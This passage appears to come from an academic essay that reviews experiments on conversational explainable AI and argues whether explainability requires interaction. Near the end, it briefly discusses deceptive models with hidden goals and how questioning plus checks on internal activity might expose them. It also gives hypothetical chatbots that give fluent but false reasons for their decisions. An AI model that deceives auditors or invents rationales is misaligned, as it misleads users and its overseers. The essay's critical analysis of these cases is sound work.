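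In another experiment, people predicted whether a system would answer a question about a picture correctly. Some of them saw a short, manually written list of the system's strengths and weaknesses, for example that it almost always fails when it has to read letters or numbers. The list raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.9%.

Ferguson and colleagues write that explanations become considerably more useful when people can explore or edit them. But these two experiments compared fixed explanations with each other or with no explanation, and the team describes its work on interaction as still formative. The abstract of a preprint version, *Reframing Explanation as an Interactive Medium*, adds that many teams in the DARPA programme were getting better results when users interacted with explanations, but gives no figures.

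Slack and colleagues compared their conversational system, TalkToModel, with a dashboard. According to He and colleagues, most participants preferred the conversation and performed better with it. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, object that the evaluation did not rigorously test whether users understood the model better. Both descriptions can be true, because a person can find an answer quickly with a good tool and still be unable to predict the model without it.

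The board-game dialogues that Madumal and colleagues collected came from only 14 people, and they leave open how much the players learned.

### Whether asking questions improves understanding

Mindlin and colleagues set out to measure understanding directly. Their model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age and occupation. One group of participants read a report containing all the available explanations. The other clicked on prepared questions, such as which details mattered most, and the answers appeared one at a time in a chat window.

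Participants first guessed the model's predictions from general knowledge, then studied the explanations, and finally guessed again on the same cases without help. The two groups did about equally well at the start, but the group that had chosen its questions did better at the end (p = 0.004). The published statistic implies that a randomly chosen member of that group would outscore a randomly chosen reader of the report about 65% of the time, counting ties as half.

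The groups did not differ significantly in felt understanding or confidence. They also did equally well on tests immediately after each explanation, so the advantage appeared only in the final test.

The main weakness is that Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people but analysed only 107. Those removed included participants who justified their final predictions by "work-life balance", an invented detail that the explanations always ranked last. These people had presumably learned little, and removing more of them from one group than from the other would distort the comparison. The remaining groups were almost the same size (53 and 54), which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

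Mindlin and colleagues also compared the 15 people who improved most with the 15 who improved least. The best learners usually asked which details mattered most, then what would happen if one of them changed. But both groups rated the answers about changing one detail as the least useful. A designer who relied on these ratings might have removed the questions that the best learners asked most.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, let people ask questions in their own words. (This is a different team from the one that surveyed definitions of explainability.) They recruited 60 people who had never taken part in XAI research. Each person saw explanations of the same answers from three image classifiers, mostly in the form of highlighted parts of the picture. Participants had to choose the classifier that would be most accurate on new pictures.

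Twenty participants then discussed an explanation with EMCEE, a language model that the researchers had built from LLaVA-1.5 and trained on artificial conversations about explanations. Another twenty talked to LLaVA-1.5 itself, and the last twenty had 15 minutes to reread the explanation. Everyone then took the test again. The table averages the results over the four explanation methods in the study.

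| Group | Correct choices before | Correct choices after | Felt understanding before (1–7) | Felt understanding after (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reread the explanation | 45% | 47% | 4.15 | 4.10 |
| Talked to LLaVA-1.5 | 46% | 54% | 3.90 | 4.70 |
| Talked to EMCEE | 46% | 67% | 3.90 | 5.20 |

Guessing would give 33%. The test had five questions, so the EMCEE group gained about one correct answer per person. Only five people in each group saw any one explanation method, too few to tell which method benefits most from discussion.

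The comparison gave conversation an advantage, because the people who reread the explanation received no new information. Those who talked could ask what a deep learning model was, and 87 of their 358 questions were about general concepts like this. A good manual might have helped them just as much. Participants' trust in the explanations rose from 4.1 to 5.0 on the seven-point scale, although some of the answers they received were probably false. Annotators judged between 80% and 87% of a sample of EMCEE's answers to be factually correct, depending on the type of question.

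In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave their comparison group something like that manual. They had 42 people predict hourly bicycle rentals with help from a readable model and plots of how it used each input. They had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. In half of the practice cases, the model's prediction was badly wrong.

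During 16 practice rounds with feedback, participants could either question a language model or consult written questions and answers. They then predicted new cases and answered questions about the model without either kind of help.

| Measure | Conversation | Written guidance | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model answered correctly | 50% | 47% | 20% by guessing |
| Model's weak spots identified | 34% | 31% | 17% by guessing |
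| Average error, in rentals | 100.73 | 97.87 | 120.56 for the model alone |

None of the differences between the groups is statistically significant. Kruschel and colleagues call the results preliminary, but write that they would not expect them to change substantially even with a much larger sample. That is too confident, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference in average error, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 10 rentals in favour of the conversation to about 15 in favour of the written guidance. Participants as a whole beat the model by 21 rentals, so a true advantage of 10 would be well worth having, and this experiment could easily have missed it.

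### Whether conversation makes people rely on bad advice

Gaole He and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 306 people and a task close to the loan officer's. Participants judged ten loan applications, each described by eleven details such as the applicant's income and credit history. They decided on each one alone, then again after seeing advice from an AI system that was right about seven of the ten.

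One group saw the advice without an explanation. A second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP, counterfactuals and a tool for changing an applicant's details. A third got the same explanations by clicking on prepared questions in a chat. A fourth used a similar chat that also steered them towards comparing the system's reasons with their own. The fifth could type any question to an assistant based on GPT-4, which chose among the same methods and put the results into words.

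| Group | Agreed with the advice | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 74% | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 65% |
| Chat with prepared questions | 89% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 67% |
| Chat that also raised the user's own reasons | 85% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 64% |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 89% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 63% |

Every group with explanations followed the advice more often than the group without, and was worse at keeping a correct decision when the advice was bad. People who used GPT-4 kept their correct decision against bad advice only 11% of the time, significantly less often than people with the dashboard. Only people who used the chat with prepared questions were significantly better at accepting good advice than the group without explanations. Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, and no group's average matched the system's accuracy of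 70%.

The sum of RAIR and RSR is 0.92 without an explanation, 0.79 with the dashboard and 0.59 with GPT-4. Switching at random would give an average sum of 1, so there is no sign that any of the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. The sums are only a rough guide, because the system made three mistakes and each person's RSR therefore depends on at most three applications.

The paper's tests don't support the claim in its abstract that conversation gave users a better understanding of the system than the dashboard did. Users' perceived understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two chats with prepared questions. Trust differed on only one of three scales, and only between people who had explanations and people who had none.

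The GPT-4 group did significantly worse on a test of understanding than the other groups that received explanations. He and colleagues asked participants which three details most influenced their own decisions, then compared the answers with SHAP's ranking of the details that most influenced the system. This measures agreement as much as understanding. An officer who knew that the system relied on credit history, but thought income mattered more, would get a low score for naming income.

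### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suggest that participants relied on bad advice because of the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to overestimate how well one understands something. A loan officer who has read a fluent account of the network's reasons may feel she can judge its advice and so stop checking it. As evidence, He and colleagues report that participants who felt they understood the system better, found the explanations more useful or trusted the system more also tended to over-rely on it.

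This is a plausible explanation, but they inferred the illusion instead of measuring it. To measure it, they could have asked people to rate their understanding before and after a test on how the system works. A sharp drop in the ratings would have been good evidence of an illusion.

These figures could have other causes. The GPT-4 group took 62 minutes on average, compared with 34 for the dashboard group and 22 for the group without explanations, so some participants may have deferred to the system because they were tired. Others may have been persuaded by well-written arguments without feeling that they understood the system any better.

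Interaction does not always inflate people's sense of understanding. In the experiment by Mindlin and colleagues, people who chose their own questions understood more than those who read the report, but didn't feel that they understood more.

### A study that repeats earlier figures

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) seems to confirm these findings in another field. In the study, 57 people with experience of AI checked 20 alerts from a system that detects attacks on drone networks. The system was wrong about six of them. One group had no explanation, one had a dashboard and one could chat with a language model. As in the loan experiment, the chat group agreed with the system most often and had the lowest RSR.

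For agreement, switching, RAIR and RSR, the averages and standard deviations match those of He and colleagues' three corresponding groups to the last published digit. The test statistics also match, although He and colleagues calculated theirs from five groups and 306 people. For accuracy, the test statistic, the standard deviations and the average of the group without explanations match, but the other two averages differ.

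The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, because this kind of statistic grows with the number of participants. By a rough calculation, averages and standard deviations like those for agreement would give a value near 9 with 57 people and near 35 with 306, yet both papers report 33.66. Nguyen and colleagues do not cite the loan experiment or explain the match. Unless someone explains it, their reliance figures should not count as independent evidence.

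Their ratings of felt understanding (3.78 for the chat, 3.68 for the dashboard) and trust (4.23 and 4.20) do not have this problem, but the differences are tiny for groups of 19.

### Correcting misreadings of an explanation

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied a different failure, in which people draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. They interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. Each person saw three explanations of one applicant's score: an attribution, a counterfactual and a set of curves showing how the score would change with each input.

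The participants read the displayed information correctly but inferred much that it did not show. Four assumed that the attribution showed in which direction an input should change. (In the earlier example of the curved income score, this mistake would lead the applicant to earn more and lose points.) Seven thought that the inputs in the counterfactual must be the most important. All nine tried to judge importance from the curves, for instance by picking the steepest.

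Showing people all three explanations together on a dashboard did not reliably help. Some people thought a second explanation confirmed their misreading of the first. An ordinary chatbot, which answered each question with the right kind of explanation, did not reliably help either. It never told people that the explanation they had started with could not answer their question, so they kept their wrong idea of what that explanation meant.

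Xuan and colleagues therefore built the Explanation Navigator. When a user asks a question, the system checks whether the explanation on display can answer it. If not, it explains why, then shows one that can. The researchers tested it with 316 people, who each saw either attributions or curves for two sample applicants. One group had only the explanation and a brief note about it. The second had a chatbot that described the explanation's limits but offered no alternative. The third had the full Navigator.

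All three groups then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without a chatbot. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Explanation | Brief note only | Chatbot explains limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Curves | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |

These improvements are large and statistically significant. But the right answer to six of the ten questions was that one could not tell from the explanation. Someone who gave that answer every time would score 60%, which is higher than the average for three of the six groups. People who used either chatbot got used to hearing that an explanation had limits, and some may simply have learned to say "cannot tell" more often. That can't be the Navigator's whole effect, because its users averaged 76%. Even if they got all six of these questions right, they must have answered at least 40% of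 the other four correctly.

The test measures how well people understand the explanations, and someone could pass it while knowing little about the network. It also doesn't show that the conversation was necessary, because the comparison group had no list of what the display could not show. A printed list might have prevented many of the same mistakes. Xuan and colleagues reasonably argue that such a list would burden readers, who would have to work out which limits matter to them, but they did not test this.

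### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what they compared with conversation, as well as in size and in how participants could ask questions.

| Study | Comparison | How people asked | Help removed for the test | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mindlin and colleagues | A report with all the explanations | Prepared questions | Yes | 53–54 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Rereading the explanation | Free text | Yes | 20 |
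| Kruschel and colleagues | Written guidance on the same plots | Free text | Yes | About 21 |
| He and colleagues | A dashboard, or no explanation | Prepared questions, or free text with GPT-4 | No | 61–62 |
| Xuan and colleagues (online study) | The explanation with a brief note | Free text | Yes | 51–54 |

Much of the apparent benefit of conversation may come from the extra information that accompanied it. Conversation produced its largest gains in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Xuan and colleagues, where it also gave people information that the comparison group lacked. When Kruschel and colleagues gave both groups guidance, they found no clear difference between them. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the dashboard and the chats contained the same explanations, and chatting did not significantly improve understanding.

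Mindlin and colleagues' study is the exception, because its two groups had access to the same explanations and the interactive group still did better. One possible reason is that the other group's report presented everything at once. The interactive group clicked on questions and read prepared kinds of answer, much as Kruschel and colleagues' comparison group did with its written questions and answers. Both results would then suggest that choosing what to read next helps, without showing whether typing one's own questions adds anything. Sample size could also explain the difference, since the bicycle experiment was too small to detect an advantage of the size that Mindlin and colleagues found.

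The dashboard in the study by He and colleagues was also interactive, since it included a tool for changing an applicant's details. The comparison therefore shows only that the chats did not clearly improve on the dashboard, not that interaction is useless.

The results on reliance conflict less with the others than they seem to, because the experiments set different tasks. In He and colleagues' experiment, people saw the system's advice and could accept it. Mindlin and colleagues asked people to predict the model's output, so there was no advice to accept. An explanation could help a loan officer predict the network and also make her too willing to follow its advice, though nobody has yet shown both effects in the same people.

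The two experiments that least restricted the language model's answers also used models that developers have long since replaced. Newer models probably make fewer factual errors than EMCEE did, but they may be more persuasive than GPT-4, which would make overreliance worse.

### What such experiments can establish

An experiment can show that one kind of interaction helped certain people with a certain task more than a stated alternative did. This is the right kind of evidence for a lender choosing between a letter and a dialogue, provided the experiment compares the dialogue with the best letter the lender could write.

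It is harder to show that the interaction itself caused the improvement. Researchers could test this by pairing each person who holds a conversation with someone who only reads the transcript. Both would get the same information in the same order, but only one would have chosen it. None of these experiments included this comparison, and none tested co-construction in the full sense, in which both sides settle what needs explaining. The Navigator comes closest because it responds to signs that the user has misunderstood, but the researchers decided beforehand what counted as understanding.

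Experiments can also refute factual claims that people make in support of a definition. In Kruschel and colleagues' study, the people with written guidance also had plots and practice with feedback, but no conversation. They answered 47% of the questions about the model correctly, when guessing would have given 20%. This result counts against the claim that nobody can come to understand a model without conversation, which someone might use to argue that explainability requires conversation.

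A definition itself cannot be refuted this way. Suppose 60% of applicants could predict the lender's decisions after reading a letter, and 80% after a dialogue. Someone who calls a system explainable if a typical applicant can come to understand it might say that the letter was enough and the dialogue was an improvement. Someone who regards explaining as a joint activity could reply that the letter informed people without explaining anything to them. Both would accept the percentages, so a larger sample would not settle their disagreement.

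## Whether a system must interact to count as explainable

Someone who says that explainability requires interaction may mean any of four things:

1. Interaction often helps people understand a system.
2. Some people cannot understand a system without it.
3. A system has to offer interaction to count as explainable.
4. Explanation is interaction, so without an exchange nobody has explained anything.

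Experiments can support or undermine the first two claims. The last two are about what to call "explainable" or "an explanation", so testing them means checking which systems they include and exclude.

### Who claims what

Many papers that seem to require interaction claim only that it helps. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), which proposes design principles for AI that explains things, recommends "conversational follow-up" for users who need to resolve uncertainty or probe an explanation's reasoning. It also recommends safeguards against invented content, because experts warned of "embellished answers". *X-SYS*, by Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2026), assumes that someone has already decided to make an explanation system interactive and describes what that system must then do, such as keep explanations usable when the model or its data change.

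Kim and colleagues call conversation over many turns "essential" to the kind of interpretability they propose, but add that their approach is "not the right tool for all uses of interpretability". They think explaining something complex in a single answer is inefficient, which is a weaker claim than saying it can't be done.

Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, argue that the conversation around an explanation is "a critical constituent" of its effectiveness, but they still call a faithful chart an explanation when it is "conversationally inert". They treat the whole sequence of turns as the unit of explanation only when the explanation takes place in conversation.

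It is harder to find anyone who says outright that some people cannot understand without interaction. Leue and colleagues come close, since they think one piece of information is seldom enough and describe explaining as a two-way social process. But their definition of an explainable system does not require the explainee to reply.

The 2026 handbook by Rohlfing and colleagues requires both the human and the AI to be active partners, but it is defining *social* explainable AI, which leaves room for other kinds of explainable systems. The earlier co-construction account by Rohlfing and her co-authors is also mainly about everyday explaining, which they distinguish from scientific explanation.

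Chaput, Cordier and Mille (2021), in *Explanation for Humans, for Machines, for Human-Machine Interactions?*, come closest to saying that an explainable system must offer interaction. They want every decision model to come with an explanation agent that learns from its users, and they would link the model's validation to the agent's. They also describe an explanation as "a complex process that is co-constructed with the users", and complain that transparent models provide "no real explanation".

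Even they don't use the word this way consistently. In their loan example, a bank tells an applicant that he would have got the loan with a salary of 1,500 instead of 1,200. They call this message an explanation, though they object that the bank made it for users without involving them. Elsewhere they write that a simple model imitating a complex one gives the user an explanation but not a complete explanation process. So their view may be that a good *process* of explaining involves the user, which is compatible with calling the bank's message an explanation.

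*Agent-Based Explanations in AI*, by Ciatto, Schumacher and colleagues, takes nearly the opposite view. In the paper, I_A(X) is how easily an agent A, which can be a person or a program, makes sense of an object X. Explaining X means producing another object X′ that some agent finds easier to make sense of, so that I_A(X′) > I_A(X). When X is a model, X′ must also behave similarly on the same data. For example, a clerk might turn the lender's neural network into a short list of rules. If he finds the list clearer than the network but the applicant does not, Ciatto and colleagues suggest that he and the applicant talk.

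They treat interaction as a remedy for explanations that have failed. But their definition is very easy to satisfy, because it requires X′ to be clearer to some agent, not to any particular one. The clerk has therefore explained the network even if his list helps only him.

### Three arguments for requiring interaction

One argument for requiring interaction is that nobody knows beforehand exactly what the explainee is missing. In the dialogue about the refused loan, for instance, nobody could have foreseen the question about the new job.

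How much this matters depends on the model. Suppose the applicant might want to know the result for any of ten incomes, ten debts and ten lengths of service. The published formula covers all 1,000 combinations in one line. A neural network has no such short formula, so a letter would have to list the results one by one. Xuan and colleagues limited their credit model to six inputs so that participants would have less to consider, but six inputs with ten values each would still give a million combinations. Letting her enter her own figures and running the network on them is much easier. Unpredictable questions are therefore a good reason to offer interactive access to an opaque model, though a form with a few boxes might be enough.

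A form cannot answer every question. In the loan example from Chaput and colleagues, the applicant might want to know why the limit is 1,500. He asks whether he is too poor to get a loan. The program answers no and explains that the risk was too high because the bank's data contain many more loans that customers did not fully repay than loans they did. His question reveals a misunderstanding that the bank can then correct. A longer letter could also have corrected it, but only if someone at the bank had anticipated it.

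Another argument is that an explainer who gets no response cannot tell whether the explanation worked. Mathur and Desai describe Margaret, a 72-year-old who uses an app to manage her medication. The app advises her to discuss something with her doctor, and she asks what she said that caused concern. It replies with her fatigue frequency, her average blood pressure and a "medication adherence score" of 61%. She reads the reply twice, puts the phone down and doesn't raise the matter at her next appointment. The figures were accurate, but the app had no way to detect that they hadn't helped her.

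This shows why an explainer should look for signs of understanding, but it doesn't show that people always give them when they understand. Another patient might read the same figures, understand them and tell her doctor. The explanation would have succeeded, although the app would have no more evidence of that than it had in Margaret's case.

An explainer can also test an explanation before using it. Leue and colleagues want the gain in understanding to be measurable, partly so that somebody can monitor whether the user needs more information. Monitoring every user would require a response from each one. But the definition Leue and colleagues give mentions only a representative of the target group, so a lender can test a letter on a sample of applicants before sending it to anyone else. Some readers may still be confused, and the lender won't know which ones.

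Mathur and Desai argue that timing, tone, the system's apparent personality and what the user has said before influence how an explanation works. They describe a student, Kimi, who gets the same type of algebra problem wrong for the third time in one session. Each time, her AI tutor tells her to subtract 3 from both sides and divide by 2, but her mistake is about which term to isolate first. A human tutor would have noticed the pattern and tried something else.

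Mathur and Desai's scenarios are composites based on earlier research, so they illustrate what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does. Kimi's case also shows that interaction alone isn't enough. The software could have used her three wrong answers to find the misunderstanding, but it gave the same explanation every time.

Even if conversation matters as much as Mathur and Desai think, it doesn't follow that explanations have to be conversations. A letter also has a tone and can arrive at a good or bad time. And something can affect whether an explanation works without being part of it, as the applicant's reading glasses do.

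### Explanations that succeed without an exchange

People can learn from written explanations, which challenges the view that explanation is interaction. An applicant who redoes the calculation from the published formula understands her refusal well enough to predict what would change it, without anyone answering questions for her. In the bicycle rental experiment, people who had written guidance but no conversation also learned a good deal about the model.

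Treating writing as a slow form of conversation, because the lender imagined the applicant's questions and answered them in advance, would make nearly every letter interactive. The view would then no longer exclude the static explanations that its supporters criticise. One could instead say that the applicant explained the refusal to herself. Chaput and colleagues allow for this in their own summary of research on explanation, where they say that systems should make it easier for people to find an explanation "with or without help". If people can find one without help, an exchange isn't necessary.

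The claim that some people cannot understand without interaction is more plausible. Xuan and colleagues found that further information often didn't correct a misreading, because people couldn't tell from it that they had made one.

Yet Xuan and colleagues based their solution partly on research about written texts. Refutation texts describe a common mistake, explain why it is wrong and give the correct account. They can change readers' minds more effectively than the correct account alone, without any interaction. Unlike a text, a conversation can reveal which mistake a particular person is making. But Xuan and colleagues' interviews identified eight kinds of unsupported conclusion across three types of explanation, and a leaflet could address all eight, though readers might have to work out which corrections applied to them.

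Even a good leaflet surely won't help some people, such as applicants who read poorly or have a misunderstanding that nobody foresaw. A better leaflet would fail fewer people. Their difficulty is a reason to offer them a conversation, but the leaflet is still an explanation for everyone else.

### The act, the product and the ability

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), the philosopher Peter Achinstein distinguishes the act of explaining from its product. In his account, a person explains something by saying or writing words intended to make it understandable, and the product is what she puts forward. He thinks one cannot identify the product without mentioning the act, because the same words can serve different purposes. A clerk who says "You owe 20,000" may be explaining why an application was refused or telling the applicant off.

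This view gives some support to the case for interaction, since it makes explanation something people do and not merely a collection of true sentences. But the act depends on the speaker's intention and doesn't need a reply. A lender's employee who writes to an applicant to make a refusal understandable is explaining it, even if the applicant never replies.

The distinction removes part of the disagreement. We can describe the act of explaining as an exchange, at least when two people are talking, and still use "explanation" for what either of them could write down afterwards. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) describes a game in which reasoning agents exchange explanations to arrive at the most robust one, and somebody who missed the game could still read the result. Ciatto and colleagues remark that people tend to use "explanation"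 for a whole sequence, in which one party produces a clearer account and another makes sense of it.

"Explainable" refers to an ability, so a system can be explainable before anyone has asked about it. This is compatible with the claim that an explainable system must *offer* interaction. A washable shirt must be able to survive washing even if nobody ever washes it, and an explainable system might likewise need to be capable of an exchange that nobody ever starts.

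Even if explanation is interaction, the system itself may not have to interact. It would be explainable if somebody could hold the right sort of exchange about it. That could be a clerk with the formula and a telephone, even if the scoring program returned only a number. The conclusion that the system must interact also depends on the assumption that it must explain itself, which most of the software engineers' definitions contradict.

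### What a conversation may leave out

Kim and colleagues discuss several objections to their own proposal, including that a conversation leaves nothing for people to examine together. A picture with highlighted pixels or a set of rules looks much the same to everyone, so people can share it, criticise it and reach agreement about it. They reply that the model writes a summary report at the end, which the user can check against her own understanding and improve with the model's help.

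For a loan decision, a summary written by the model is probably not enough, because the model may omit or misreport something. A full transcript would be safer, especially with a record of every computation. Zhu and colleagues expect that systems of AI agents will need "verifiable logging" and other safeguards before organisations can rely on them in critical settings.

The summary also creates a problem for the view that explanation is interaction, although Kim and colleagues don't claim this. If an auditor who took no part in the conversation can learn from the summary why the lender refused the applicant, then a fixed document has explained the refusal to her. If she can't, the summary doesn't solve the problem of the missing record.

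Conversations are also hard to repeat. Two applicants with identical files may ask different questions and form different ideas of why the lender refused them. Kim and colleagues point out that people prefer different ways of understanding a subject even if they went to the same school and work on the same project. Small changes in wording can also alter a language model's answer considerably. This makes it difficult to compare two methods or find out why one worked better.

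Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of human participants for quick, cheap tests. They also consider making the model's output less random, but accept that its answers would still vary with the wording of the prompt. If ordinary software computes every result, as in TalkToModel, two applicants with identical files who ask about the same change will at least get the same figure, even if the language model phrases it differently.

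A conversation may also miss whatever the user doesn't ask about. Kim and colleagues admit that it is an inefficient way to get a complete account of a model. They suggest, as a partial answer, that the model should provide information without being asked, but they write that models often lack information about why they perform well or badly. For example, a model that handles long documents poorly may lack information about this weakness, so it can't warn the user. The researchers hope that a person can discover such things by working through hypothetical cases with the model. A developer might have time for this, but an applicant who wants to know about one refusal probably won't.

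A fixed report can leave things out too, but an auditor can compare it with a checklist before any applicant receives it. With an interactive system, the auditor can't check in advance what will be said, but could require the system to raise certain topics in every conversation.

Finally, a model may be uncooperative or deceptive. Kim and colleagues concede that direct inspection may be better for high-stakes uses such as auditing a model for hidden goals. They still see some value in conversation, because a deceptive model would have to give consistent answers to many questions, perhaps while researchers altered its internal activity. They compare this to questioning a suspect whose claims the police can check against physical evidence.

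The comparison works best when there is physical evidence. Language models also contradict themselves when nothing suggests deception, so an inconsistency on its own is weak evidence of deception. A consistent story may still be false. Most of the evidence would come from the checks on the model's internal activity.

This concession is awkward for anyone who makes interaction a condition of explainability. Suppose researchers worked out by inspection exactly how a network reached its decisions and published an account that auditors could follow. On their view, the network would still not be explainable until somebody added a way to ask questions.

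### Four systems compared

The four claims are easier to assess when applied to particular systems. In the first example below, the lender uses its original formula. In the other three, it uses a neural network that refused the applicant because of her postcode.

- **Scoring sheet.** The lender publishes the formula and the cut-off with a worked example. Nobody answers questions.
- **Inventive chatbot.** A fluent chatbot tells the applicant that her debt was the reason. She asks what would happen if she paid off half of it, and the chatbot says she would pass. It even checks her understanding by asking her to predict another case. She pays off 10,000, applies again and gets another refusal.
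- **Fixed report.** A letter tells her that the network would have approved the same application from a neighbouring postcode, and would still have refused her with half the debt. The lender has checked both statements by rerunning the network. It doesn't answer questions.
- **Faithful interactive explainer.** Software answers her questions by running the network, and passes any question it can't compute to a member of staff.

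The table shows what follows from each claim. "Possibly" means that the result also depends on what else one requires, such as truth or a measurable gain in understanding.

| System | Interaction often helps | Some people need interaction | Explainable systems must offer it | Explanation is interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring sheet | Possibly explainable | Possibly explainable, but not to people who need a dialogue | Not explainable | Explains nothing by itself |
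| Inventive chatbot | Possibly explainable | Possibly explainable | Possibly explainable | Explains, unless explanations must also be true |
| Fixed report | Possibly explainable | Possibly explainable, but not to people who need a dialogue | Not explainable | Explains nothing by itself |
| Faithful interactive explainer | Possibly explainable | Possibly explainable, including to people who need a dialogue | Possibly explainable | Explains |

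People who claim only that interaction often helps don't have to accept any strange conclusions. They can call the scoring sheet explainable if typical applicants learn enough from it, and still recommend adding a dialogue. Those who think some people need interaction have to say which people, because the sheet may explain the formula to an auditor but not to an applicant who can't use it without help.

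If every explainable system must offer interaction, the published formula is unexplainable. Chaput and colleagues would presumably accept this, given what they say about transparent models. But if the lender replaced the formula with the network and the faithful interactive explainer, its system would become explainable by this standard, even though applicants could no longer see the rule that decides their cases. Letting a clerk answer questions about the formula would avoid this result, but then the system itself would not have to interact.

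The chatbot is the hardest case for the view that explanation is interaction. It responded to the applicant's questions, kept track of what she believed and checked her understanding, which is everything that supporters of co-construction look for. But the formal version of their account does not ensure that the understanding the explainer aims for is correct.

Few people would want to call the chatbot's answers a good explanation, and supporters of interaction have reasons to reject them. Mathur and Desai discuss a similar case, in which a man asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination. It replies that he is travelling with a child and likes the outdoors. He can't tell whether these details influenced the recommendation or the assistant put the reason together afterwards, and Mathur and Desai warn that such fluent answers may lead people to trust the assistant too much. Chaput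 and colleagues criticise imitation models because they may reason differently from the original. But their own loan example has the same weakness, since it doesn't show how the program worked out why the limit was 1,500.

A definition has to require true explanations to exclude the chatbot, and that requirement is separate from interaction. Leue and colleagues exclude it without requiring any exchange, because the chatbot's reasons are not provably correct. Their definition would accept the fixed report if the letter measurably helped typical applicants. The handbook's definition doesn't mention correctness, so the chatbot might qualify under it as social explainable AI.

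If an explanation must be both interactive and true, neither the chatbot nor the fixed report qualifies. Yet the report gave the applicant the real reason for her refusal and grounds to contest it, while the chatbot's answers persuaded her to spend 10,000 on a change that made no difference. A definition of "explainable" that puts both systems in the same category isn't much use to a bank choosing between them. Requiring only interaction is worse, because the chatbot would then count as having explained the refusal and the report would not.

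Everyone can accept the faithful interactive explainer, provided that applicants understand its answers. It can do more than the report, such as telling the applicant what would happen if she changed jobs, but it is also harder to maintain. If the lender retrains the network between two of her questions, the answers may be inconsistent, the kind of problem Labarta and colleagues want designers to plan for. A lender that can afford the explainer has good reason to prefer it because it answers more questions, but the report had already answered the applicant's original question.
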